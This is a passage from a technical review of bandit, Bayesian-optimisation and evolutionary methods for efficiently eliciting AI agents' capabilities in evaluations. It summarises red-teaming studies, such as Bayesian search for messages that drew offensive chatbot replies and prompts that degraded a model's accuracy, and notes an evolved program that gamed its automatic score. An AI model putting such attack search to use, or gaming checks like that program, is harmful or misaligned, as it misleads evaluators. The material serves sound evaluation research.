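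UCB also works better than halving when successes are rare. While every configuration has zero successes, the one with the fewest runs has the highest score, so UCB divides the runs equally among them. It begins to concentrate runs only after one succeeds.

Zhou and colleagues released their method as BanditEval and tested it on lists of 103 to 205 models, prompts and sampling settings. It typically found the best option, or one practically as good, with 5% to 15% of the evaluations needed to test every option in full. On one list of 153 models answering 805 instructions, it did so in every trial with 8% of the evaluations, while methods that chose evaluations at random needed 80% to 90%.

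These percentages don't carry over directly to agent tests, which have far fewer tasks, so the number of runs per configuration is a better guide to cost than the percentage saved. Eight percent of 153 × 805 evaluations is about 9,900, or 64 per model. An evaluator with 100 tasks would use most of them to get 64 runs per configuration. At $10 a run, 9,900 runs would cost $99,000.

The number required depends mainly on how close the competitors are. If a configuration is Δ below the best, the number of runs needed to rule it out is roughly proportional to 1/Δ². Adding this up over all the inferior configurations gives a measure of difficulty,

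H = Σ 1/Δ².

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, a 2012 survey, gives the simple regret of one strategy as roughly exp(−cn/(H ln K)) for n runs and K options, where c is a constant and H scales with the inverse square of the gaps between the best option and the others. If those gaps shrink from 20 points to 5, the strategy therefore needs about 16 times as many runs.

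In Zhou and colleagues' data, H was 4,462 for the list of 153 models but 107,445 for 205 prompts given to a single model. Finding the best prompt for one model is therefore likely to be harder than finding the best model in a list. Mistakes between close competitors matter least, though, because choosing a prompt that is 1 point worse than the best gives a simple regret of only 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues have a second algorithm for harder lists, which also predicts missing results from patterns in the results so far. The share of all possible runs it needed was about 10 percentage points lower than the first algorithm's on the hardest lists, but 2 to 3 points higher on easy ones.

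### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses chance instead of a bonus. It describes what the evaluator knows about each configuration's success rate with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give the procedure:

1. Start every configuration at α = 1 and β = 1, which treats all success rates as equally likely.
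2. Draw one random success rate from each configuration's distribution.
3. Run the configuration with the highest draw.
4. If the run succeeds, add 1 to that configuration's α. If it fails, add 1 to its β. Then return to step 2.

A configuration with few runs has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high value from it and runs that configuration again. In Russo and colleagues' example, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third 2 times in 5. The algorithm picks the first 82% of the time and the third 18% of the time. It almost never picks the second, because the evidence that it is worse than the first is already strong.

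Thompson designed the method for the gambler's problem, so in a very long search it gives nearly all its runs to the apparent best configuration and takes a long time to confirm that the runner-up is worse. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) solves this with a "top-two" version. In half of the steps, it runs the configuration with the highest draw. In the other half, it redraws until a different configuration has the highest draw, and runs that one. Over a long search, the best configuration gets about half the runs and its closest competitors get most of the rest.

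*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi et al., 2023) introduced FormatSpread, an early use of Thompson sampling in AI testing. FormatSpread measures how much a prompt's layout affects accuracy by varying details such as capital letters, spaces and colons without changing the wording. In one case, removing the colons from a prompt raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. FormatSpread uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst, and the second search reuses the results of the first. The spread is the difference between the two formats' scores.

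With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, an average of 160 per format, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread. Splitting the evaluations equally came within 4 points, and UCB within 11. UCB may have done poorly because its bonus was too large. In the version that Sclar and colleagues used, a format with 160 evaluations would have a bonus of about 44 points at the end of the search, while the formula in BanditEval would give 8. An evaluator who uses UCB should therefore test the bonus on saved results before paying for new runs.

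For GPT-3.5, the median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Current models may be less sensitive, but the experiment is still a useful comparison of the algorithms.

Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, retested BanditEval and FormatSpread's Thompson sampling. Their own method ranks configurations by a Gittins index, a score based on what further runs might reveal and what they cost. It often brought simple regret close to zero for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything. When all evaluations cost the same, Thompson sampling did about as well on lists of 103 and 122 configurations but clearly worse on lists of 1,500. However, the better version of Xie and colleagues' method had the advantage of starting with a rough estimate of each benchmark's difficulty, taken from the saved results. In a new evaluation,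 that estimate would have to come from a pilot or from similar tasks.

The most practical method may depend on waiting time. If each run takes an hour, an algorithm that waits for each result before choosing the next run needs 80 days for 1,920 runs. Batches of 32 reduce that to 60 hours, and successive halving takes six hours if the evaluator can run 320 agents at once. Larger batches make UCB less efficient, and Zhou and colleagues found that batches of 128 did much worse than batches of 32. For agents that work for hours, halving with a long first round is usually more practical.

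### Unequal costs and several objectives

So far we have assumed that every run costs the same, but a configuration with a large token budget can cost many times more per run than a simple one. Suppose configuration A succeeds 30% of the time at $2 a run and configuration B succeeds 40% of the time at $20 a run. A produces 7.5 times as many successes per dollar, despite its lower success rate.

*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for each view of the problem. The first extends UCB to maximise value per unit of cost. It adds a bonus to a configuration's average on each objective, such as accuracy and speed, and multiplies the sums together. It then divides the product by a deliberately low estimate of the cost per run, and runs the configuration with the highest ratio. This suits someone who wants to collect successes at low cost during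 the search. It does not suit an evaluator looking for the highest success rate, because it could spend most of the budget on A.

The second algorithm looks for the Pareto set, which contains every configuration that no other configuration beats on all objectives at once. A and B both belong to it. A third configuration that succeeded 25% of the time at $5 would not, since A is both cheaper and better. The algorithm goes through these steps:

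1. Add up the cost of one run of each unresolved configuration, and use the total to set how many runs each should have had by the end of the round.
2. Bring every unresolved configuration up to that number.
3. Compare all pairs on every objective, and find the configuration whose place inside or outside the set is clearest.
4. Record that decision and stop testing the configuration.
5. Repeat until one configuration is left, and put it in the set.

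The Pareto set is useful when evaluators do not know who the attacker will be, because it shows the best success rate available at each price.

Xue and colleagues tested the first algorithm on 108 configurations answering school mathematics questions and 132 answering questions about everyday physics. At the largest budgets, its cumulative regret was 65% lower than that of equal shares on mathematics and 83% lower on physics. They tested the second algorithm on 14 configurations from each list. It identified the wrong Pareto set in 0.4% of mathematics trials and 14.8% of physics trials, while equal shares did so in 2.6% and 27.0%. At the smallest budgets, equal shares were competitive.

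Most of that improvement came from eliminating configurations, and little came from accounting for costs. A similar algorithm that ignored costs had error rates of 0.6% and 16.4%. However, the most expensive configuration in these tests used at most 1.6 times as many tokens as the cheapest, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents, whose costs can differ far more. The second algorithm also requires each configuration's cost in advance. Agents' costs vary from run to run, so an evaluator would have to estimate them from a pilot and keep some money in reserve.

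### Related configurations, changing models and missing options

Standard bandit algorithms treat the configurations as independent, but two prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. A formula shows how much more precise this makes a comparison on shared tasks. If σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two configurations' results and σ_AB is their covariance, then the variance of the difference between their average scores on k shared tasks is

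(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB) / k.

The covariance term disappears when the configurations run on separate random tasks. If both configurations succeed half the time and their results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference with 60 tasks per configuration is 5.8 percentage points for shared tasks and 9.1 for separate ones.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, measured the effect of giving every scaffold the same questions by replaying 24 scaffold searches. They tested most scaffolds on 60 of 300 questions and looked at pairs whose true scores were within 3 points of each other. Sharing questions raised the share of these pairs ranked correctly from 63% to 65% when the questions were chosen at random, and from 67% to 73% when they were chosen because some scaffolds passed them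 and others failed. Successive halving can easily use shared tasks, but the basic BanditEval algorithm loses some of this benefit because it picks tasks at random for each configuration.

The algorithms also assume that success rates stay the same during the search. If a developer updates a hosted model halfway through, or a website that the agent relies on changes, configurations tested before the change are not comparable with those tested after it. The evaluator should use a fixed model version where the developer offers one, and can also test the same reference configuration in every round to detect changes, as Liu and colleagues do in their scaffold test. This repeated test detects only large changes. With 35 runs before a change and 40 after, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the evaluator would probably miss a 10-point drop.

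A bandit algorithm can find only the best configuration on its list. If the evaluator draws 64 configurations at random from a space of 15,360, there is a 96% chance that at least one is in the top 5% of the space, but only a 47% chance that one is in the top 1%. Raising the chance of a top-1% configuration to 95% takes about 300 configurations. UCB and Thompson sampling can take new configurations at any time, since both give untested ones a chance to run. With halving, the evaluator has to give each new configuration as many runs as the remaining ones have had, on the same tasks, before comparing them.

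## Predicting untested configurations with Bayesian optimisation

Bandit algorithms learn about a configuration only by running it, so each one needs at least a few runs. Giving five runs to each of the 15,360 configurations in the earlier example would cost $768,000. Bayesian optimisation avoids running most of them. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and uses it to predict the score of an untested configuration from the scores of similar ones. The surrogate also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, which helps the evaluator decide what to test next.

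### The loop

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Test some configurations chosen at random or spread evenly over the space.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
3. Use an acquisition rule to calculate how worthwhile it would be to test each remaining configuration.
4. Test the one with the highest value, add the result to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

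An evaluator who has already run a screening experiment can use its 16 configurations for step 1.

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of all configurations as correlated normal variables. A function called the kernel sets each correlation, close to 1 for nearly identical configurations and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose that configurations average m with a standard deviation of s, and that one of them has scored y with a standard error of e. For another configuration whose correlation with it is ρ, the prediction is

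mean = m + ρs²/(s² + e²) × (y − m)

variance = s² − ρ²s⁴/(s² + e²).

If m is 30%, s is 10 points, y is 50% and e is 5 points, a closely related configuration with ρ = 0.8 has a predicted score of 42.8% with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. A distantly related one with ρ = 0.1 has a predicted score of 31.6%, and its standard deviation is still almost 10 points. With many tested configurations, the calculation is the same but uses matrices.

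The main alternative is the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It splits the tested configurations into a good group, such as the top fifth, and the rest, and estimates how common each setting is in each. It then proposes configurations whose settings are more typical of the good group. If 60% of the good group had a search tool and 25% of the rest did, having the tool counts in a configuration's favour by a factor of 2.4. The basic version treats each setting separately, so it can miss a tool that helps only with a large token budget, but a multivariate version accounts for combinations of settings.

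### Expected improvement

The usual acquisition rule is expected improvement, the average number of points by which a configuration would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the best score is f⁺ and the surrogate predicts a score of μ with standard deviation σ, then

EI = (μ − f⁺)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f⁺)/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. Here are two candidates when the best score is 40%:

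| | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 40% | Average gain if it does | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 3 points | 25% | 1.8 points | 0.45 points |
| B | 30% | 15 points | 25% | 9.0 points | 2.3 points |

For both configurations, z is −0.67, Φ(z) is 0.252 and φ(z) is 0.319. A's expected improvement is −2 × 0.252 + 3 × 0.319 = 0.45, and B's is −10 × 0.252 + 15 × 0.319 = 2.3. The search therefore tests B first, although its predicted score is 8 points lower. The two are equally likely to beat 40%, but B could beat it by much more, and a bad result wastes only the runs used to test it.

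When scores are noisy, f⁺ should be the surrogate's estimate for the best tested configuration, because the highest raw score is probably inflated by luck. If some configurations cost more to test than others, the evaluator can divide each one's expected improvement by its cost. If B cost ten times as much to test as A, the evaluator would test A first.

### Describing a configuration in numbers

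A kernel measures how similar two configurations are. Similarity is easy to define for token budgets but not for scaffolds, which have no natural order. A common solution is to give each scaffold its own yes/no column, which makes every pair of scaffolds equally different. The surrogate then can't predict how an untested scaffold will differ from the others.

In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) face this problem with the on/off features of a coding agent's scaffold. They code each feature as −1 or +1 and group the features by function, such as caching or memory. The surrogate has a term for each group and a weaker one for pairs of groups, to allow for interactions. In one hand-tuned version of the scaffold, a feature that shortened tool outputs ran before the cache, so the cache stored shortened text and the agent later lacked details it needed.

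Some settings exist only under some scaffolds. A limit on how often the planner may revise its plan, for instance, requires a planner. Filling in a made-up value where a setting doesn't apply can cause a Gaussian process to treat two identical plain loops as different. The tree-structured estimator, named for how it handles this case, uses such a setting only in configurations that have it.

Prompts have to be converted into vectors, which a language encoder can do. But the widely used encoder BERT produces 768 numbers per prompt, far too many for a Gaussian process to learn from with only a few dozen results. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, encode a prompt's instructions and worked examples separately. A small neural network, trained on the scores as they arrive, then reduces the two vectors to 10 numbers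 that help to predict performance. Prompts with similar wording can still perform differently. Removing a prompt's colons made a large difference in the FormatSpread experiments, but it would probably leave the prompt's vector almost unchanged.

Pass/fail results are noisy, so the surrogate needs the number of runs behind each score. If a configuration passes 0 of 10 runs, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, and the surrogate would treat the true pass rate as exactly zero. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a more sensible estimate of 8%, with a standard error of about 9 points. If every configuration in the initial set fails, the surrogate has no differences in score to fit, and the evaluator needs partial credit or easier tasks, as with halving.

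### Screening with cheap tests

Multi-fidelity search uses tests that need little compute to decide which configurations to run on tests that need more. A test can need less compute if it has fewer tasks or shorter runs.

Hyperband, which Schneider and colleagues use, varies the number of tasks. It repeats successive halving with different starting points, since nobody knows in advance whether to test many configurations briefly or a few thoroughly. With 80 questions and a minimum of 10 per prompt, their version works like this:

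| Prompts at the start | Questions each at the start | Prompts left as the questions double |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 4, then 2, then 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 3, then 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | – |

Ordinary Hyperband fills the starting places at random. Schneider and colleagues' method, HbBoPs, fills them with the prompts that have the highest expected improvement.

If each test uses too few tasks, the search can follow noise. In one trial of HARBOR, all 19 tests used the same 8 tasks, because dividing expected gain by cost always favoured the cheapest test. Three configurations with entirely different features tied for the best score, 2 out of 8. With all the optional features off, the agent solved none of these tasks, though it solved 15 of the 89 in the full suite. At that overall rate, a configuration no better than this baseline would solve at least 2 of 8 tasks about 40% of the time.

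More tasks would reduce that noise, but shorter runs can be wrong however many there are. Write ρ for the correlation, across configurations, between true success rates in short and long runs, and s for the standard deviation of the long-run rates. Even if short runs revealed the short-run rates perfectly, the remaining uncertainty about a configuration's long-run rate would be

s√(1 − ρ²).

If s is 10 points, the short runs reduce the uncertainty to 4.4 points when the correlation is 0.9, but only to 8.7 points when it is 0.5.

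The correlation between scores at small and large token budgets can be negative when an ability appears only at large budgets. A scaffold that keeps detailed notes might succeed 5% of the time with 5 million tokens and 50% with 50 million, while a plain loop goes from 15% to 25%. Screening at 5 million tokens would then discard the scaffold that does better at 50 million.

To measure the correlation, an evaluator can test about 15 varied configurations at both lengths. The short and long scores should come from separate runs, because a run that succeeds within 5 million tokens also counts as a success at 50 million, which would inflate the correlation. If the correlation is low, the evaluator should save money by running fewer tasks, each at full length. Even if it is high, some long runs should go to configurations that did badly in short ones, in case a few of them do well with more tokens.

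### Comparisons with random search

Lee and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to find messages that made a chatbot, BlenderBot-3B, give replies that an automatic classifier labelled offensive. They sent it 20,000 messages from each of five pools of between 63,000 and 1 million. The table shows the share of sent messages that produced an offensive reply.

| Pool of messages | Random choice | Surrogate | Most offensive messages first | Surrogate that also uses the message's offensiveness |
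|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

The surrogate was far better than random choice, but so was sending the most offensive messages first. On the three pools from dialogue datasets, combining the two improved on the simple ranking by less than one percentage point. The ranking requires the classifier to score the whole pool, which takes little compute compared with running a large model. An evaluator who has a similar signal that is easy to compute should try it alone before building a surrogate.

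Lee and colleagues had 20,000 tests to learn from, and searches with only a few dozen have gained much less. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which tunes programs that call a language model in several stages. A language model writes candidate instructions, and successful runs of the program supply worked examples. MIPRO then uses a multivariate tree-structured estimator to search for the best combination, testing each one it tries on a small batch of questions and periodically retesting the leader on the full training set.

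MIPRO did best on five of the seven tasks, but most of the comparisons varied both the search method and what it was allowed to change. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared the search methods alone on three tasks by having the surrogate and random search both choose only the worked examples. The surrogate scored 77.4% to random search's 75.4% on a logic task, 46.2% to 45.8% on question answering, and 37.6% to 37.2% on finding evidence for claims. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Random search over examples alone beat the full MIPRO on flower classification, 94.1% to 88.6%, and on heart-disease diagnosis, 79.2% to 74.2%.

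HARBOR is closer to what an evaluator of agents would do, but its gains were no larger than chance could explain. Sengupta and Wang tested GPT-5.4 nano on 89 command-line tasks. It solved 15 with every optional feature off and 17 with the best hand-tuned set of five. HARBOR started from the hand-tuning results, used a simpler regression in place of the full Gaussian process, and took the equivalent of about 3.5 runs of the whole suite. The configuration it chose also solved 17 tasks, with only two features on. The standard error of such a count from chance alone is up to 3.7 tasks.

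Five configurations that HARBOR proposed each solved between 14 and 19 tasks. The features in the one that solved 19 never activated, so it was effectively another run of the baseline. Sengupta and Wang later added a four-minute check on one easy task to confirm that each setting has some effect, and any automated search should have a similar check. Across all configurations, 81 of the 89 tasks were solved at least once, and they treat the gap between 17 and 81 as a measure of what better search could gain. But repeated runs of a single configuration would also produce much of that gap. If every task had an 18% chance of success on each run, 12 runs would be expected to solve 81 of them at least once.

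### Comparisons with halving and bandits

HbBoPs shows how much of the benefit comes from the surrogate and how much from stopping bad tests early. Schneider and colleagues combined 5 instructions with 50 sets of worked examples to make 250 prompts, and compared methods on ten tasks with three language models. Each method could make as many model calls as testing 25 prompts in full would take. On a scale where the best prompt has an error of 0 and the worst an error of 1, these were the average test errors:

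| Method | Surrogate | Stops bad tests early | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | No | No | 0.214 |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | Yes | No | 0.211 |
| MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO | Yes | No | 0.198 |
| Successive halving | No | Yes | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | Yes | Yes | 0.150 |

Plain Bayesian optimisation was barely better than random search. Successive halving, which has no surrogate, beat both plain Bayesian optimisation and MIPROv2. After a quarter of the budget, the median test error of HbBoPs was 4% to 7% lower than that of halving, depending on the language model. By the end, the median difference was within 1% for all three language models. Part of the early lead probably arose because halving was scheduled over the full budget and still had about 60 prompts in contention after a quarter of it.

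Xie and colleagues also compared their bandit method with Bayesian optimisation. On lists of 103 to 152 configurations with 805 to 1,000 questions, the bandit method reached low regret with much less testing. One of the Bayesian methods tested each chosen configuration on every question, which is wasteful when a few dozen would rule it out. On lists of 1,500 configurations, the Bayesian methods sometimes did slightly better, particularly when there were few questions.

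Agent evaluations resemble that last case, with many possible configurations and few tasks. A surrogate is therefore worth trying when the evaluator can afford to test only a small fraction of the configurations. If there is enough money for a reasonable first round on every configuration, successive halving is simpler and will probably do as well.

### Checking that the surrogate can predict

A surrogate helps only if similar configurations get similar scores. After the first 30 or so tests, the evaluator can leave out each configuration in turn, predict its score from the others, and check whether the predictions rank them in roughly the right order. If they don't, random choice followed by halving is a better use of the remaining money.

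When choosing between configurations, ranking them correctly matters more than keeping the average error low. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) compares several lower-compute substitutes for running multi-step scaffolds in full, including a language model's predictions of their scores. Those predictions had the smallest average error but almost no correlation with the real scores, so they were useless for choosing between scaffolds.

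Language models may be more useful for proposing tests than for predicting scores. *Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) tuned systems that look up documents before answering a question. The options included 35 language models, 13 ways of turning text into vectors, and numerical settings such as how many passages to retrieve. On three benchmarks, an AI agent did at least as well in 10 tests as random search and a tree-structured estimator did in 30. After each test, the agent read a diagnosis of the failed questions, whereas the other methods received only the score. The agent also had public rankings of the language models, which would be less help to an evaluator testing one particular model. An agent can also be combined with Bayesian optimisation. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) gives an agent a surrogate to consult, so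 the agent doesn't have to estimate scores and uncertainties itself.

Like bandit algorithms, these surrogates are limited to the options on the list. When Lee and colleagues let their search replace a few words in each message as well as choose messages, the share of messages that drew offensive replies rose from 10.3% to 39.1% on the Bloom pool.

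## Generating new prompts and scaffolds with evolutionary search

A search can also generate configurations that were not listed in advance. An evolutionary search keeps an archive of the configurations it has tested, picks one or more as parents, uses a language model to propose a modified version, tests that version and updates the archive. Because a scaffold is a program, the language model can change anything in it, from the wording of a prompt to the way the agent stores its notes.

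### One generation, step by step

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced ADAS, an early system of this kind. Its archive starts with standard hand-written agents, such as one that revises its own answers. A language model called the "meta agent" reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent, writes it as code and checks twice that the idea is new. The new agent then answers validation questions, with up to five attempts at repair if its code fails, and joins the archive with its score. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent after 25 rounds of search combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored well when they first appeared.

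ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, built at the company Sakana AI, is more selective about parents. It divides the archive into separate populations called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. A generation goes like this:

1. Pick an island at random, then pick a parent from it, favouring programs with high scores and few children.
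2. Add a few other programs from the archive as inspiration, some high-scoring and some random.
3. Choose a language model from a pool, using a bandit algorithm that favours models whose earlier changes brought large improvements. Have it edit the parent, rewrite it or combine it with another program.
4. If the result is almost identical to a program already on the island, ask a language model whether the difference is meaningful, and discard the result if it isn't.
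5. Run the new program and store it with its score and any written feedback.

One of its rules for choosing a parent gives each program the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(F − m))) × 1 / (1 + N),

where F is the program's score, m is the median score on the island, N is the number of children the program already has, and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. Suppose that λ is 10 and that three scaffolds score 20%, 30% and 40%. Before any of them has children, their chances of selection are 18%, 33% and 49%. Once they have 0, 1 and 4 children, the chances are 40%, 38% and 22%, so the search turns to the scaffolds it has neglected.

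Lange and colleagues used the system to design scaffolds for AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, allowing at most 10 model calls per problem. After 75 generations, the best scaffold used seven calls. Three solved the problem in different styles, three criticised the solutions and one wrote the final answer.

### Written reflections on failures

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves only prompts, but it gives the model writing the next version much more information than a score, which doesn't show what went wrong. It runs the current prompt on a few tasks and collects the transcripts, along with any error messages or failed rubric items. A language model then diagnoses the failures in writing and revises the prompt. GEPA retests the new prompt on the same tasks and runs it on the full validation set only if it does better than the old one.

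GEPA also chooses parents differently, drawing them from the prompts that have the best score on at least one task. A prompt that is mediocre on average can therefore survive because it solves a task the others fail. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always building on the prompt with the highest average.

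Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, which Schneider and colleagues also tested, reached 58.7. GEPA used most of its runs to validate prompts rather than to find out what was wrong with them. Prompts it evolved on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 9 points, so an evaluator may be able to do some of the searching on a cheaper model.

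Agrawal and colleagues also used the search to look for a prompt that would make a model fail. Adding irrelevant facts about honey and dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer template without filling it in. An evaluator could accidentally cause the same kind of under-elicitation, and would find it by reading a few transcripts.

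### Comparison with random sampling

Those tests compared GEPA with other optimisers. A harder test for any evolutionary method is whether it beats asking a language model for many independent attempts and keeping the best. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran that comparison, partly at Sakana AI itself, using two simple methods. Independent random sampling gives the model the same request each time. Sequential sampling shows it three earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, and restarts from scratch after ten rounds. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents.

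| Type of problem | Limit | Evolutionary method | Random sampling did as well or better | Sequential sampling did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The mathematical problems came from tests of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system, and included packing circles into a square. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so chance could have determined some of the results, but they provide little evidence that its extra components helped.

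Unequal prompts may explain why earlier comparisons favoured evolution. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints. It found its best-known packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. Both simple methods did worse with the hints, probably because the hints addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

In the experiment most relevant to evaluators, Gideoni and colleagues compared scaffolds from ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling on AIME problems, with GPT-4.1 nano answering. They used the 2024 problems for validation and the 2025 problems as the test. All three lost more than 10% of accuracy between validation and test. They also did worse on the test than majority voting, which asks the model the same question 5 or 10 times and takes the most common answer. Lange and colleagues had reported the opposite for their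 scaffold. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the scaffolds ten times, the chance that a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat a run of the randomly sampled one was 0.49.

The 2025 problems are probably harder, since majority voting also lost about 5%. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from noise. The search tested each scaffold on 30 questions, with three attempts at each. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question. With three attempts, it would be at least 2.2 points (0.5 × √20), and the highest score among 60 equally good scaffolds would be about 5 points too high on average. Retesting the most promising scaffolds with more attempts, as in successive halving, let random sampling find one that did about as well as a majority vote of ten.

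*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), identifies another source of unfair comparisons. An evolutionary method's prompts contain earlier programs, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt. With equal token budgets, evolution did better by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three it did better by 23% to 28%, all on one geometry problem where small changes to a good program kept improving the result. These margins may be slightly low, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended.

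In one of those searches, the winning program for scheduling 300 database transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. An automatic check can therefore be as easy to exploit as a judge, so someone should look at what the winning program did.

### Deciding what the search may change

In the uncertainty inequality, one of the mathematical problems, a smaller bound is better. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could use functions with twice as many terms, and rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. Restricting the options made the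 results worse in circle packing, where all three methods got stuck at the same poor packing when no circle could have a radius above 0.1.

Similarly, an evaluator must decide which parts of the configuration the search may change. If the token budget is fixed at 2.5 million, no algorithm will find an attack that takes 30 million tokens. Changing a single setting has had comparably large effects outside mathematics, as when AISI raised its token cap and when OpenAI let its model keep its reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. Before adopting a more elaborate algorithm, an evaluator should therefore ask specialists which tools, reference material and kinds of memory a real attacker would have, and let the search use them where that is safe.

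Each extra setting that the search can change gives it more ways to waste runs, but a short screening experiment can show which settings are worth including. Different methods can also handle different parts of the search. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), tuning the numbers in a half-finished program with Bayesian optimisation often did as well on mathematical problems as letting evolution continue to the end. A language model could likewise write the structure of a scaffold and leave its numerical settings to a surrogate.

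### Where feedback helps

Simple sampling does not always work best. In the machine-learning competitions, programs written without feedback almost never ran because the instructions left out quirks in the data. Gideoni and colleagues had to add code repair based on error messages to both simple methods. Prompt refinement also beat repeated sampling in Wei and colleagues' hacking tests, and Luo and colleagues found that scaffold searches did worse without feedback.

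Detailed feedback can be much more useful than a score. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) gave a coding agent the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier scaffold as searchable files. On a text-classification task, the scaffolds the agent wrote had a median accuracy of 50.0%, and the best reached 56.7%. When the agent had only code and scores, the median was 34.6% and the best was 41.3%. Adding summaries of the transcripts to the code and scores barely changed the median and lowered the best result, so the summaries apparently left out the useful details.

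Whether evolving the scaffold is the best use of that feedback depends on the task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods with equal budgets on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averages the results over three models. The starting scaffold solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt, and the evolved one solved 69.7%. With five attempts per task, the starting scaffold solved 82.0%, and the five rounds of evolution together solved 79.0%. An agent that kept the starting scaffold but could see its last attempt and whether that attempt had passed solved 87.1%.

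The result was reversed on long games, where evolving a scaffold for each game scored 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3 than retrying with a fixed scaffold, and 11% higher on another set of games. These games have unfamiliar rules, leave plenty of room for improvement and give feedback at many points. AISI's cyber ranges have some of the same features, so evolution may be more worthwhile there than on short hacking puzzles, though nobody in these studies tested that.

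A better scaffold can also make a model more reliable without extending what it can do. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran optimised and original scaffolds many times on the same tasks. When a small model predicted criminal charges from case descriptions, the optimised scaffold raised pass@1 by 25 points but pass@64 by only 3. Most of the gain came from cases that the model already got right some of the time with the original scaffold. An attacker with a single attempt would gain a lot from such a scaffold, but one who can easily retry would gain little.

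The optimised scaffold added more when it changed what information the agent could reach. On one question that required two searches, the original scaffold repeated the question in the second search and never found the necessary document in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searched for a name it had learned from the first search, found the document 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. An evaluator who relied on repeated attempts with the original scaffold would have concluded that the model couldn't answer the question.

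### When automated design repays its cost

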